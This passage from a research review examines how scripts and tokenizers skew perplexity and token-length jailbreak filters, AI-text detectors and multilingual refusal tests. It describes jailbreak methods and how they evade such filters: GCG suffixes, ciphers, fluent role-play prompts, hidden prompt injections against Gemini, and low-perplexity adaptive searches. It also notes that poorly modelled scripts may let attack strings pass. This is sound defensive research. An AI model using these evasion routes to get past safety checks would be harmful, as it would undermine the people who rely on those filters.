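But measuring per byte also introduces a bias between languages. The request for directions to the train station in the previous section takes 54 bytes in English, 140 in Hindi and 39 in Chinese. If a model assigned each version a total surprisal of 100 nats, they would score 2.7, 1.0 and 3.7 bits per byte. A threshold of 3 would flag only the Chinese request, because it uses fewer bytes for the same content. Dividing by code points would change the size of this bias but not remove it.

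Bits per byte also does not correct for the model's poorer predictions in languages that are rare in its training data. Text in these languages still has a higher total surprise than English text, so a filter that uses the measure needs a threshold calibrated for each script, and probably for each language.

### Thresholds from English prompts

The standard perplexity filters date from 2023, and their designers set the thresholds using text that was mostly or entirely English. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored prompts with GPT-2, whose training text was overwhelmingly English. They compared 1,407 prompts with suffixes from GCG, an automatic search method, against about 175,000 ordinary questions, instructions and code searches. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

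They measured success with the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. The filter raised false alarms because some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with non-English tokens, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

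Most of the false alarms were short and the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and token count. That raised the F2 score to 94.2%. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, and without them the score would be 99.1%.

This remedy may not work for scripts that tokenizers split into many tokens. The classifier learned that a high-perplexity prompt with few tokens is probably harmless, but a short question has few tokens only if the tokenizer encodes its language efficiently. A 12-token English question would take about 60 tokens in Odia on GPT-4o's tokenizer, as many as an English request with an attack suffix. The Odia question's perplexity might be low enough for the classifier to accept it, but the English results don't show whether it is.

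In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) computed the perplexity of prompts for five chat models, using each model's own probabilities. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in English. For the windowed filter, they used ten-token windows and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench. Unattacked AdvBench requests therefore always pass both filters. Both filters stopped practically every GCG prompt.

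Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The plain filter flagged 6.3% of these on average and the windowed one 8.9%. They considered dropping about one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defense instead.

The averages combine very different results. On the same English text and with the same procedure, the windowed filter flagged 2.5% of instructions with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco. A rule whose results vary this much between models in English is unlikely to give a stable false positive rate in Korean. A threshold set at the highest score among a few hundred English requests has no particular relation to the scores of ordinary Korean ones.

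### Rejection rates in twelve other languages

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) measured a filter's results by language in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their filter replaces the neural model with a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text from Dolma, an officially English-only collection, so a token's probability depends only on the token before it. The filter computes perplexity over a rolling window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text in Dolma would pass.

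They translated 300 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and counted rejections. In English the filter rejected one request, or 0.3%.

| Language | Script | Morphology, as the paper classes it | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Latin | hard | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | Latin | hard | 60.3% |
| Polish | Latin | hard | 52.3% |
| Czech | Latin | hard | 51.7% |
| French | Latin | simple | 37.7% |
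| German | Latin | simple | 29.0% |
| Spanish | Latin | simple | 26.3% |
| Turkish | Latin | hard | 17.3% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | hard | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | simple | 0.3% |
| Korean | Hangul | simple | 0.0% |
| Chinese | Chinese | simple | 0.0% |

These are not strictly false positive rates, because the requests are harmful. But the filter is meant to catch unnatural text, and a plain request in French is natural. A harmless French prompt would presumably be just as likely to be flagged.

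Boreiko and colleagues explain the pattern by morphology, meaning how many forms a word can take. The languages they class as hard average 41.8% and the simple ones 15.5%, though Russian and Turkish are exceptions. Script separates the languages far better. The eight written in Latin letters average 42.9% and the four in other scripts average 0.3%, with no overlap between the two groups. Among the Latin-script languages, morphology does seem to matter, again with Turkish as the exception.

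The filter's formula suggests why. To avoid probabilities of zero, it adds 1 to the count of every pair. Its tokenizer, Llama2's, has 32,000 tokens, so the probability of token *w* after token *s* is

*P*(*w* | *s*) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of *s* + 32,000).

If *s* never occurs in Dolma, every next token has a probability of 1 in 32,000. A window full of such tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold, so it passes. If *s* occurs a billion times but never before *w*, then *w* has a probability of about one in a billion after *s*. The filter therefore penalizes common tokens in an unusual order more heavily than tokens that are rare or absent in Dolma.

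Finnish and French text consists largely of short Latin pieces that are common in English but seldom combined in the same way, while Korean and Chinese text uses tokens that are rare in English data, including single bytes in predictable sequences. This explanation follows from the arithmetic and would need to be checked against the token sequences. Boreiko and colleagues add that some text in other languages slipped into Dolma, which would also help those languages pass the filter.

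The translated requests measure only how often the filter blocks natural text, so the zero rejection rate for Korean doesn't show whether it would block anything else. If the rate is zero because the filter models Korean tokens poorly, it would be just as likely to pass an attack string made of them. Checking this would require a test with Korean gibberish.

### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses only a tokenizer, without a language model, to detect disguised prompts, such as text in a simple cipher, which a capable model may decode even though a safety filter can't. Enciphered words, like misspelled ones, break into many short tokens. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens and the enciphered version into 294. The average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1, and the filter flags any prompt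 whose average is below a threshold between the two.

The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. The best thresholds were close together across four tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy, all disguises together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | about 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3 | about 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
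| GPT-4o | about 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | about 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

Accuracy ranged from 99.1% to 99.8% for single disguises. The method worked on inputs as short as about three tokens, so a sliding window of five tokens can find a disguised passage inside ordinary text. The method adds almost no computation because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

Perplexity did worse on the same task. With three small models, the scores of ordinary and disguised prompts overlapped until Zychlinski and Kainan added characters per token as a second measure. Predictable fragments may explain this overlap too, because a cipher produces many short tokens, which are often easier to guess than rare long ones.

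The filter's ability to tell ordinary text from disguised text dropped sharply when the tests included Chinese and Arabic. The paper shows the drop in a chart but gives no error rates. Better tokenizers would not solve the problem for Chinese. Many Chinese words have two characters, so even a tokenizer with one token for every word would average around two characters per token, well below the filter's threshold of 2.69, which is suited to long words spelled in letters.

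The parity ratios reported by Arimbur and colleagues give a rough estimate of characters per token in other languages. If a language needs about as many code points as English for the same sentence, its characters per token equal the English figure divided by its parity ratio. With the English figure of 4.8 on GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimates are about 3.1 for Hindi, 2.8 for Bengali and 1.0 for Odia. The threshold is 2.92, so ordinary Hindi would pass by a small margin, while many Bengali prompts and practically all Odia prompts would fail.

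Zychlinski and Kainan propose a second tokenizer as a remedy. GPT-2's has few tokens for other scripts and often breaks a character into pieces that are not valid text. When a program decodes each piece separately, it gets at least one character per piece, usually a placeholder. The lengths of the decoded pieces then add up to more than the length of the text:

*r* = (sum of the lengths of the separately decoded tokens) / (length of the text).

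For English, *r* is exactly 1. The Chinese for "how are you", 你好吗, has three characters but takes six tokens, so *r* is at least 2. In the paper's chart, *r* is 1 for English and all its disguised forms, and only Chinese and Arabic exceed that.

This determines when the filter should not apply its English threshold, but it provides no other test for the exempted text, so a Chinese or Arabic prompt would go through unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised text in non-Latin scripts, such as reversed Chinese or enciphered Arabic, because they saw no concrete evidence that such attacks work.

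The second tokenizer also does not help with languages in Latin letters that ordinary tokenizers handle badly. Mizo, for example, has 2.3 to 2.7 characters per token by the same rough guess. As long as GPT-2's tokenizer keeps Mizo's letters whole, *r* stays at 1, and the filter treats ordinary Mizo as disguised English.

### Detectors of AI-written text as an analogy

Detectors of AI-written text use the same kind of score, and researchers have tested them in more languages. They are only an analogy for prompt filters, because most of them look for text that is too predictable, while a prompt filter looks for text that is not predictable enough.

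*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compared three detectors on news articles in 18 languages. Two of them, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, were established methods that compare token probabilities under a language model. In English, they missed 0.3% and 1.7% of AI-written articles, respectively. Across all 18 languages, they missed 82.3% and 58.0% on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human articles. Binoculars missed every AI-written article in Arabic, Russian, Ukrainian, Czech, Hungarian, Slovak and Slovene.

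These detectors usually classified non-English text as human-written because it looked less predictable than AI-written English. In a prompt filter, which flags unpredictable text, the same shift would cause false alarms instead of misses. A low false positive rate for one kind of program therefore doesn't imply a low rate for the other.

La Cava and Tagarelli attribute the failures to byte-level tokenizers, which fragment non-Latin scripts and accented letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Binoculars missed 93.3% of AI-written articles in Dutch, which uses few accents, but only 50.8% in Chinese. The underlying models' proficiency in each language probably matters as well.

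The paper's own detector, Luminol-AIDetect, shuffles a text, usually by reordering its sentences, and measures how much the perplexity changes. It missed 8.7% of AI-written articles on average and flagged almost no human-written ones, although it uses the same tokenizer as Fast-DetectGPT. Since the shuffled copy is in the same language and script, much of the effect of token fragmentation on perplexity should cancel out. Accuracy still varied by language, and the detector missed 51.3% of AI-written articles in Slovene but none in Arabic, Greek or Russian.

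A second benchmark, *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates two ways a threshold can fail. It tested eight detectors on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, with each detector's threshold set on text in the same language. It then altered the AI-written texts in seven ways, including paraphrases, misspellings and extra spaces. The table shows two of the detectors: one that uses only the average log-probability of the tokens, which is perplexity in another form, and XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual model trained on labelled examples. F1 measures how good the decisions are at the chosen threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores rank AI-written text above human text regardless of threshold, and 50 is no better than chance.

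| Detector | Language | F1, unaltered | F1, altered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Hindi | 77.7 | 35.8 | 48.7 |
| Log-probability | Telugu | 82.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| Log-probability | Tamil | 79.5 | 50.2 | 61.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large | Hindi | 96.0 | 61.3 | 99.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large | Telugu | 97.7 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large | Tamil | 94.2 | 82.5 | 100.0 |

On unaltered text, log-probability works reasonably well in all three languages with a threshold set for each language. On altered Hindi it fails completely, and changing the threshold would not help because the scores no longer separate the two kinds of text. XLM-RoBERTa-Large also makes many wrong decisions on altered Hindi, but its ranking is still nearly perfect, so a new threshold would correct most of these errors. Anyone who tests a prompt filter in a new script needs to measure both its accuracy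 at the existing threshold and its ranking quality to know whether recalibration is worth trying.

Trained detectors did better on average than untrained methods, but a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, scored below the best untrained method in Hindi and Tamil. Devalla and colleagues did not test English, so their results can't show whether Hindi is harder than English under the same alterations.

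### Attacks in fluent language

A perplexity filter calibrated well for every script would still miss many successful attacks, because they contain no gibberish. The evidence comes mainly from English. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document for Google's Gemini model to read. They set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their three attack methods produce natural sentences, which have no unusual peaks in perplexity.

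The filter did work against the third method, which produces strings of random-looking tokens. In tests on the older Gemini 1.5 models, it caught 68% to 90% of these strings, with at most 1% false positives. The best window was 20 tokens long, twice the length Jain and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues warn that one window and threshold may not suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

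*Breaking the Assumptions*, the 2026 audit of six defenses, used only fluent attacks. It took 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios and invented personas, from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. Testing the perplexity filter at five thresholds produced 3,000 records, and the filter detected none of the attacks. The attack prompts had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, so a lower threshold would have blocked harmless text first.

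The average attack success rate was 11.5% with the filter and 13.3% with no defense. The filter flagged nothing, so it can't have caused that difference, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. The other four defenses against single prompts changed the average by less than three percentage points in either direction. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defense, and the audit concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice of filter.

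Even machine-made suffixes can pass perplexity filters if attackers adapt the search that produces them. When Jain and colleagues made the search favour low perplexity, nearly all the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Boreiko and colleagues later adapted the strongest search attack to their n-gram filter, and its average success across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. When they used a stricter threshold, allowing the filter to reject 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1%, the same attack rarely exceeded 25% success on Llama2. But the looser threshold rejects 38% of plain requests in French and 69% in Finnish, and the stricter one would reject at least as many.

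## Experiments that change only the tokenization

Hindi and English tests differ in script and tokens, but also in grammar, the amount of training text and the quality of any translation the test relies on. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of why models do worse in some languages, traces the gaps to three causes: languages share limited capacity in one set of parameters, tokenizers split some languages too finely, and training data and tests represent languages unevenly. If a model fails more often in Hindi, any of these could be the reason. Correlations between fragmentation and jailbreak success have the same weakness.

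Two kinds of experiment vary the tokenization and hold nearly everything else fixed. One gives a trained model the same text split into different tokens. The other trains several models with the same recipe but different tokenizers. Nearly all of this work tests capability (whether a model still answers ordinary questions correctly) rather than safety. The results help show whether a model would still answer benign requests correctly under a perturbation defense, but not whether the defense's edits would stop an attack.

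### The same text in different tokens

A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model any sequence of tokens that spells the text. The text itself stays the same, so a change in the answers must come from the segmentation. The experiments compare three kinds:

- **Canonical** segmentation is the one the tokenizer produces.
- **Random** segmentation is a draw from all those the vocabulary allows, each with the same probability.
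- **Character-level** segmentation makes every character a separate token.

Sampling every segmentation with equal probability requires an efficient method, because even a short sentence has an enormous number of segmentations. Ghosh and Jyothi represent the text as a graph whose nodes are positions in the text and whose edges are the tokens that fit between them, so each path from start to end is one segmentation. At each node, the program picks the next token with probability proportional to the number of paths from the end of that token to the end of the text. For example, if the vocabulary contains every possible piece of the word "time", four of the word's eight segmentations begin with the token "t", two with "ti", one with "tim" and one with "time", so the program picks "t" first with probability 1/2.

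A segmentation drawn uniformly at random is usually far from the canonical one, which makes the input longer as well as unfamiliar to the model. If the vocabulary contained every possible substring, each gap between two letters would be a token boundary with probability one half, so a ten-letter word would average 5.5 tokens. Real vocabularies lack most long substrings, so the actual average is higher.

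### From English to 27 languages

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 English benchmarks. Their random segmentations were all finer than the canonical one. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its canonical performance under random segmentation and 90.8% under character-level segmentation, although it had seen neither in training. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. "Near-invariance" is a fair description of Qwen but not of OLMo, whose accuracy on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4% at character level, when guessing would give about 25%.

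This robustness comes from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Models without it wrote garbled text, such as "haviin gauests", when given character-level prompts. Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both treat the strange tokens as misspellings, but a base model continues the text in the same misspelled style, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently in a separate turn. If that is right, the robustness may be weaker in languages with little instruction data, but an experiment in English can't test this.

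Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar comparison in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The drops in the table are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop.

| Model | Average score, canonical | Drop, random | Drop, character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

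Both teams tested the same Llama model. Its performance in English fell by 12.3% and 20.6%, about half the 27-language averages, though this comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. Larger size helped a little on a question-answering task, where random segmentation lowered performance by 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

These averages mostly describe languages written in Latin script, which make up 18 of the 27. Latin script did not reliably prevent losses in accuracy. When Ghosh and Jyothi made the segmentation gradually finer, Qwen3 stayed close to its accuracy with canonical segmentation in English but lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. In another of their tests, which used the models' internal representations to match sentences with their translations, Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally held up better than other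 languages, and Thai did worst.

Ghosh and Jyothi also argue that more fragmented languages are more sensitive, which their regression only partly supports. They tested in four languages whether questions with more canonical tokens per word were more likely to be answered incorrectly after re-splitting. One extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds in English and slightly less in Chinese, but by only 13% to 14% in Basque and Italian.

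A repeat of one test used segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one, to rule out length as the explanation. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, so new boundaries lower accuracy by themselves. However, English barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and French rose slightly. The average loss across 24 languages was 2.8 points, compared with at least 6.5 for unrestricted random segmentation on the same benchmark. Either the added length or the larger number of changed boundaries must account for much of the drop under unrestricted segmentation.

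Alternative segmentations can also weaken a model's refusals, although according to Ghosh and Jyothi researchers have shown this only in English.

### Languages with nothing left to split

The main comparison leaves out the nine languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits almost into single characters: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. That splitting leaves hardly any other segmentation to try on Qwen, and Llama doesn't officially support these languages, so only Gemma can be tested meaningfully on them.

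An average Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations on Qwen's tokenizer and about 10^60 on Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have exactly one on Qwen's. The results on a science benchmark reflect this:

| Language and model | Canonical | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Bengali, Gemma-3-12B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Gujarati, Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
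| Gujarati, Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 56.6% | 50.3% |

The experiment barely changed Qwen's input, so Qwen's smaller drops in both languages don't show that it is more robust than Gemma. A retokenization defense would have the same limit, since a short Gujarati prompt on Qwen may have only a few possible tokenizations, most of them nearly identical.

### Training on varied segmentations

If models are fragile because they have seen only one segmentation of each text, an obvious remedy is to train them on several. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 copies of each. In the best version, every ten copies included one with the canonical segmentation, one split into characters, and eight at graded levels in between.

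The training made the model better at science questions but left it almost as sensitive to segmentation as before. Accuracy rose by about three points under every segmentation, from 78.3% to 81.8% for canonical, 71.8% to 74.8% for random, and 66.0% to 69.2% for character-level. The gains carried over to the other languages, although the training text was all English. The drop relative to canonical accuracy went from 8.5% to 8.6% under random segmentation and from 16.0% to 15.5% under character-level segmentation. Training on thirty identical canonical copies produced most of the gain, with accuracies of 81.2% (canonical), 73.7% (random) and 67.9% (character-level).

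Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, had much more success in English. They tested a one-billion-parameter Llama on questions about the letters inside words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 29.8% of its accuracy under random segmentation. After fine-tuning with varied segmentations, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the text, and running it took no more computation. They used 10,000 training questions with ten segmentations each, roughly nine times as many questions as Ghosh and Jyothi, and their task depends directly on how words are spelled. Either difference might explain the better result.

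One common method of sampling segmentations for training favours some splits over others. Models trained with it coped with random segmentations but did worse on ones chosen to cause errors. Uniform sampling protected better against both. Steger and colleagues also tried putting ten solved examples with varied segmentation into the prompt, which requires no training. This raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama's score on re-split questions in the letter task from 72.3% to 80.7%, but helped only slightly on general benchmarks.

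### Fourteen tokenizers and one recipe

Re-splitting tests a model on segmentations it never learned, so it can't show whether a finer tokenizer would have been worse had the model trained with it from the start. To test the effect of training with different tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained the fourteen models in *TokSuite*, each with about a billion parameters. All have the same architecture and starting values and read the same documents in the same order, but each uses a different existing tokenizer. English made up 40% of the training tokens, and Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish 15% each.

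The benchmark starts from very easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, which most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers altered these questions in ways that real users might. The roughly 5,000 items include misspellings, scanning errors, missing spaces, extra or missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard, romanization, changed word endings and decorative Unicode letters. Some items cover arithmetic and science notation. The score is again the relative drop in accuracy. "Noise" means typos, scanning errors, spacing mistakes and similar damage.

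| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Accuracy, unaltered | Drop, all changes | Drop, noise in English | Drop, noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 4.39 | 76% | 17% | 10% | 18% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 5.79 | 80% | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.56 | 86% | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.73 | 85% | 24% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.78 | 87% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
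| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | 1.82 | 85% | 27% | 14% | 21% |

Noise caused an average drop of 21% in languages other than English, compared with 15% in English. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenizers splitting noisy words in the wrong places. Without the space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), for example, Llama's tokenizer produces four pieces that match no meaningful part of either word. Errors don't always make the segmentation worse, though. Two of the tokenizers split the correct Turkish *saatteki* ("in the hour") as *sa-atte-ki*, but split the misspelled *saatdeki* into its actual parts, *saat-de-ki*.

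TokenMonster did best overall, despite being trained only on English. It looks ahead before choosing a split, and it gives a word the same tokens whether or not the word follows a space or starts with a capital letter. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust. ByT5 reads bytes, so a typo changes just one or two tokens. It lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar errors.

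The smaller drops for TokenMonster and ByT5 come with longer token sequences. ByT5 needs nearly four times as many tokens per word as the most compact tokenizer in the set, and 7.72 per word in Farsi. The two models also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, so comparing relative drops favors them. Multiplying each model's accuracy on unaltered questions by the share it retains gives about 63% correct on altered questions for TokenMonster, 62% for ByT5, 64% for Llama and 67% for XGLM. These estimates are rough because the drops are averages over unequal categories, but they show no advantage for TokenMonster or ByT5. The same problem appears in a side experiment with a method that converts a model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. The method cut the Gemma 2 model's drop from 26% to 17%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered questions from 86% to 65%.

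Most of the differences between tokenizers are also small compared with chance variation. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version from three random starting points and got drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. The amount of training text also differed between models because each received the same number of tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. When the researchers retrained four models on identical text, the drops were between 23% and 25%, but the four did not include TokenMonster or ByT5. TokenMonster's 17% still stands out, but the differences among the tokenizers between 22% and 27% are too small to rank them reliably.

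Larger models and more training can evidently reduce the losses from noise a good deal, at least on easy questions. This gives some reason to doubt the conclusion of Altıntaş and colleagues that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training does. In their own results, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama lost 9% to noise in English and 14% in other languages, while the one-billion version lost 15% and 24%. Qwen's own eight-billion-parameter base model lost 11% overall, compared with 26% for the small Qwen-style model, which has the same tokenizer but far less training.

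Reading bytes does not guarantee robustness either. BLT-1B, a separately trained model that groups bytes as it reads them, lost 21% overall, while 20 outside models lost 16% on average. In languages other than English, it lost 23% to noise, compared with 16% for the outside models. These models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched set.

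Some changes to the text hurt accuracy with nearly every tokenizer. Romanizing the text reduced accuracy by 60% on average in Chinese and 55% in Farsi. Decorative Unicode letters, such as circled ones, reduced accuracy by 53% in English, but by only 11% with XGLM, whose tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which turns many of them back into plain letters. Homoglyphs reduced accuracy by 11% in English. Zero-width characters had almost no effect in Chinese but lowered accuracy by 24% in Farsi, which uses some of them in normal spelling.

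### A pattern that splits words at vowel signs

Tokenizers differ in many ways, so comparing even matched models can't show which tokenizer feature is responsible for a difference in their results. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) changed only the pre-tokenization pattern, which defines what counts as a word.

GPT-2's pattern, which many later tokenizers inherited, defines a word as an unbroken run of Unicode letters. Unicode puts combining marks, including Devanagari vowel signs and the virama, in a different category. The word नेपाली ("Nepali") alternates three consonants with three vowel signs, so the pattern cuts it into six chunks. Since no token can span two chunks, a text has at least as many tokens as chunks, whatever the vocabulary or the training data. If the pattern allows letters and marks together, the word stays in one chunk.

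Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers on half English and half one other language. The two in each pair differed only in this pattern. The table gives tokens per word, with the theoretical minimum for the letters-only pattern in the second column:

| Language | Minimum, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
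| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

The letters-only tokenizers came within 2.2% of their minimum, so more data could hardly have helped them. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the Nepali figure by 1.7% with the letters-only pattern and by 33.9% with the repaired pattern. With the repair, English text needs about 2% more tokens because Nepali words now take up some of the vocabulary.

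The defect affects all 17 abugida languages that Regmi and colleagues checked. It multiplies the number of chunks by 9.02 in Thai, by 2.95 in Hindi and by 1.47 in Tibetan, where a punctuation mark already separates the syllables. Latin, Cyrillic, Hangul and Chinese text is unaffected if it is in NFC, but a decomposed French word would split at its accents. Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew text barely changes, because writers leave out most vowel marks. In a sample sentence with the marks added, the factor was 6.50 for Arabic and 6.14 for Hebrew. A test on Arabic news would therefore miss the problem, which would appear in scripture, poetry and textbooks.

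GPT-4o's tokenizer already has the repaired pattern, but the old one remains common. Regmi and colleagues found it in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation repositories on Hugging Face that they could classify. Some of these models may be unaffected, because the pattern makes no difference to a model that reads only English. The old pattern probably explains why Qwen leaves so little to re-split in eight of the nine languages that Ghosh and Jyothi excluded, since those eight use abugidas. The ninth, Armenian, has an alphabet, so its fragmentation must have another cause, most likely a vocabulary with few Armenian pieces.

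The repair also improved a small language model with 268 million parameters, which predicted Nepali text 4.4% better in bits per byte than a model with the old pattern trained with equal computation. It was still 0.65% better when the model with the old pattern was trained on the same amount of text, which took 59% more computation. Each result comes from a single training run, and a gap of 0.65% could easily be chance.

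A more thorough remedy would be to build tokens from grapheme clusters instead of bytes, so that a vowel sign always stays with its consonant. Regmi and colleagues give the example of Grapheme Pair Encoding, which other researchers proposed for Tamil, Sinhala and Hindi.

None of these tests involved altered characters, and the repair could reduce robustness to such changes. A wrong vowel sign changes only its own chunk under the letters-only pattern, but under the repaired pattern it can break up a whole word, as in English. Nepali text, including attack strings, would then take less computation to process but be more fragile under random edits.

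### Fewer tokens without better answers

Across TokSuite's fourteen tokenizers, Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant link between tokens per word and performance on the benchmark, though with fourteen cases they could have detected only a strong link. This result offers little support for the idea that reducing fragmentation helps, as it should if fragmentation itself causes failures.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested the idea more directly, with people's names. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, in the spellings people actually use in Devanagari and Latin letters. They asked models whether the two names belonged to one person, keeping the question in the same language while changing the script of the names. With a Marathi question, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the matching pairs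 in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected almost all non-matching pairs in both scripts.

The Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens and the usual Latin spellings 5.7. Gopal and colleagues replaced the Devanagari names with the output of five automatic romanization schemes, which took 7.7 to 10.4 tokens. This closed between half and four fifths of the token gap but almost none of the accuracy gap. Averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, accuracy on the Marathi questions was 53.7% in Devanagari, 52.3% to 54.8% with automatic romanization, and 70.6% with the usual Latin spelling. On English questions, automatic romanization lowered accuracy from 66.7% to between 55.0% and 57.9%.

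The experiment changes more than the token count, because automatic romanization schemes rarely produce a name's familiar spelling. They matched it for at most 4.5% of names and turned "Eliot" into "iliyata". A model might fail on such a string no matter how few tokens it takes. Gopal and colleagues did not test correct but unusual Latin spellings, which would have separated the two effects. They did show that converting a name to Latin letters and cutting its tokens by a third or more is not enough.

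Their other measurements suggest that fragmentation has a small influence. Switching to Latin script helped more with names that had more Devanagari tokens relative to Latin ones, but the correlation was only 0.15. Llama and Gemma split the Devanagari names into about 10 and 9 tokens, far fewer than Qwen, but had script gaps of comparable size. Surface features such as token counts were barely better than chance at predicting which pairs would be sensitive to script.

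Much of Qwen's failure came from its threshold for answering yes. For each pair, Gopal and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and added the same constant to every difference. On held-out Devanagari names with Marathi questions, this raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9% without changing any tokens. The scores still ranked pairs somewhat better in Latin letters, so the script affected the model's ability to tell names apart as well as its threshold. The threshold was also a problem in a second test with 374 pairs in Malayalam, where Qwen accepted only 5.3% of the matching pairs even though a matching pair outscored a non-matching one 92.5% of the time.

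## Jailbreak benchmarks across languages and scripts

Most evidence on refusals outside English comes from jailbreak benchmarks, which present harmful requests in many languages and measure how often models comply. These benchmarks define a successful attack differently, and two of them reach opposite conclusions about romanized text.

### One attack template in ten languages

For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter sent six models 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench in ten languages, with and without two attacks. One attack rewrites the request as a logical formula. The other uses a template, which earlier researchers had optimized for GPT-4o, that combines instructions not to refuse with a suffix. GPT-4o was also the judge, labelling each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Native speakers checked a sample of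 the labels in every language except Swahili.

The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that received an unsafe answer with the template. The sixth model, Qwen2.5-14B, behaved much like the smaller Qwen.

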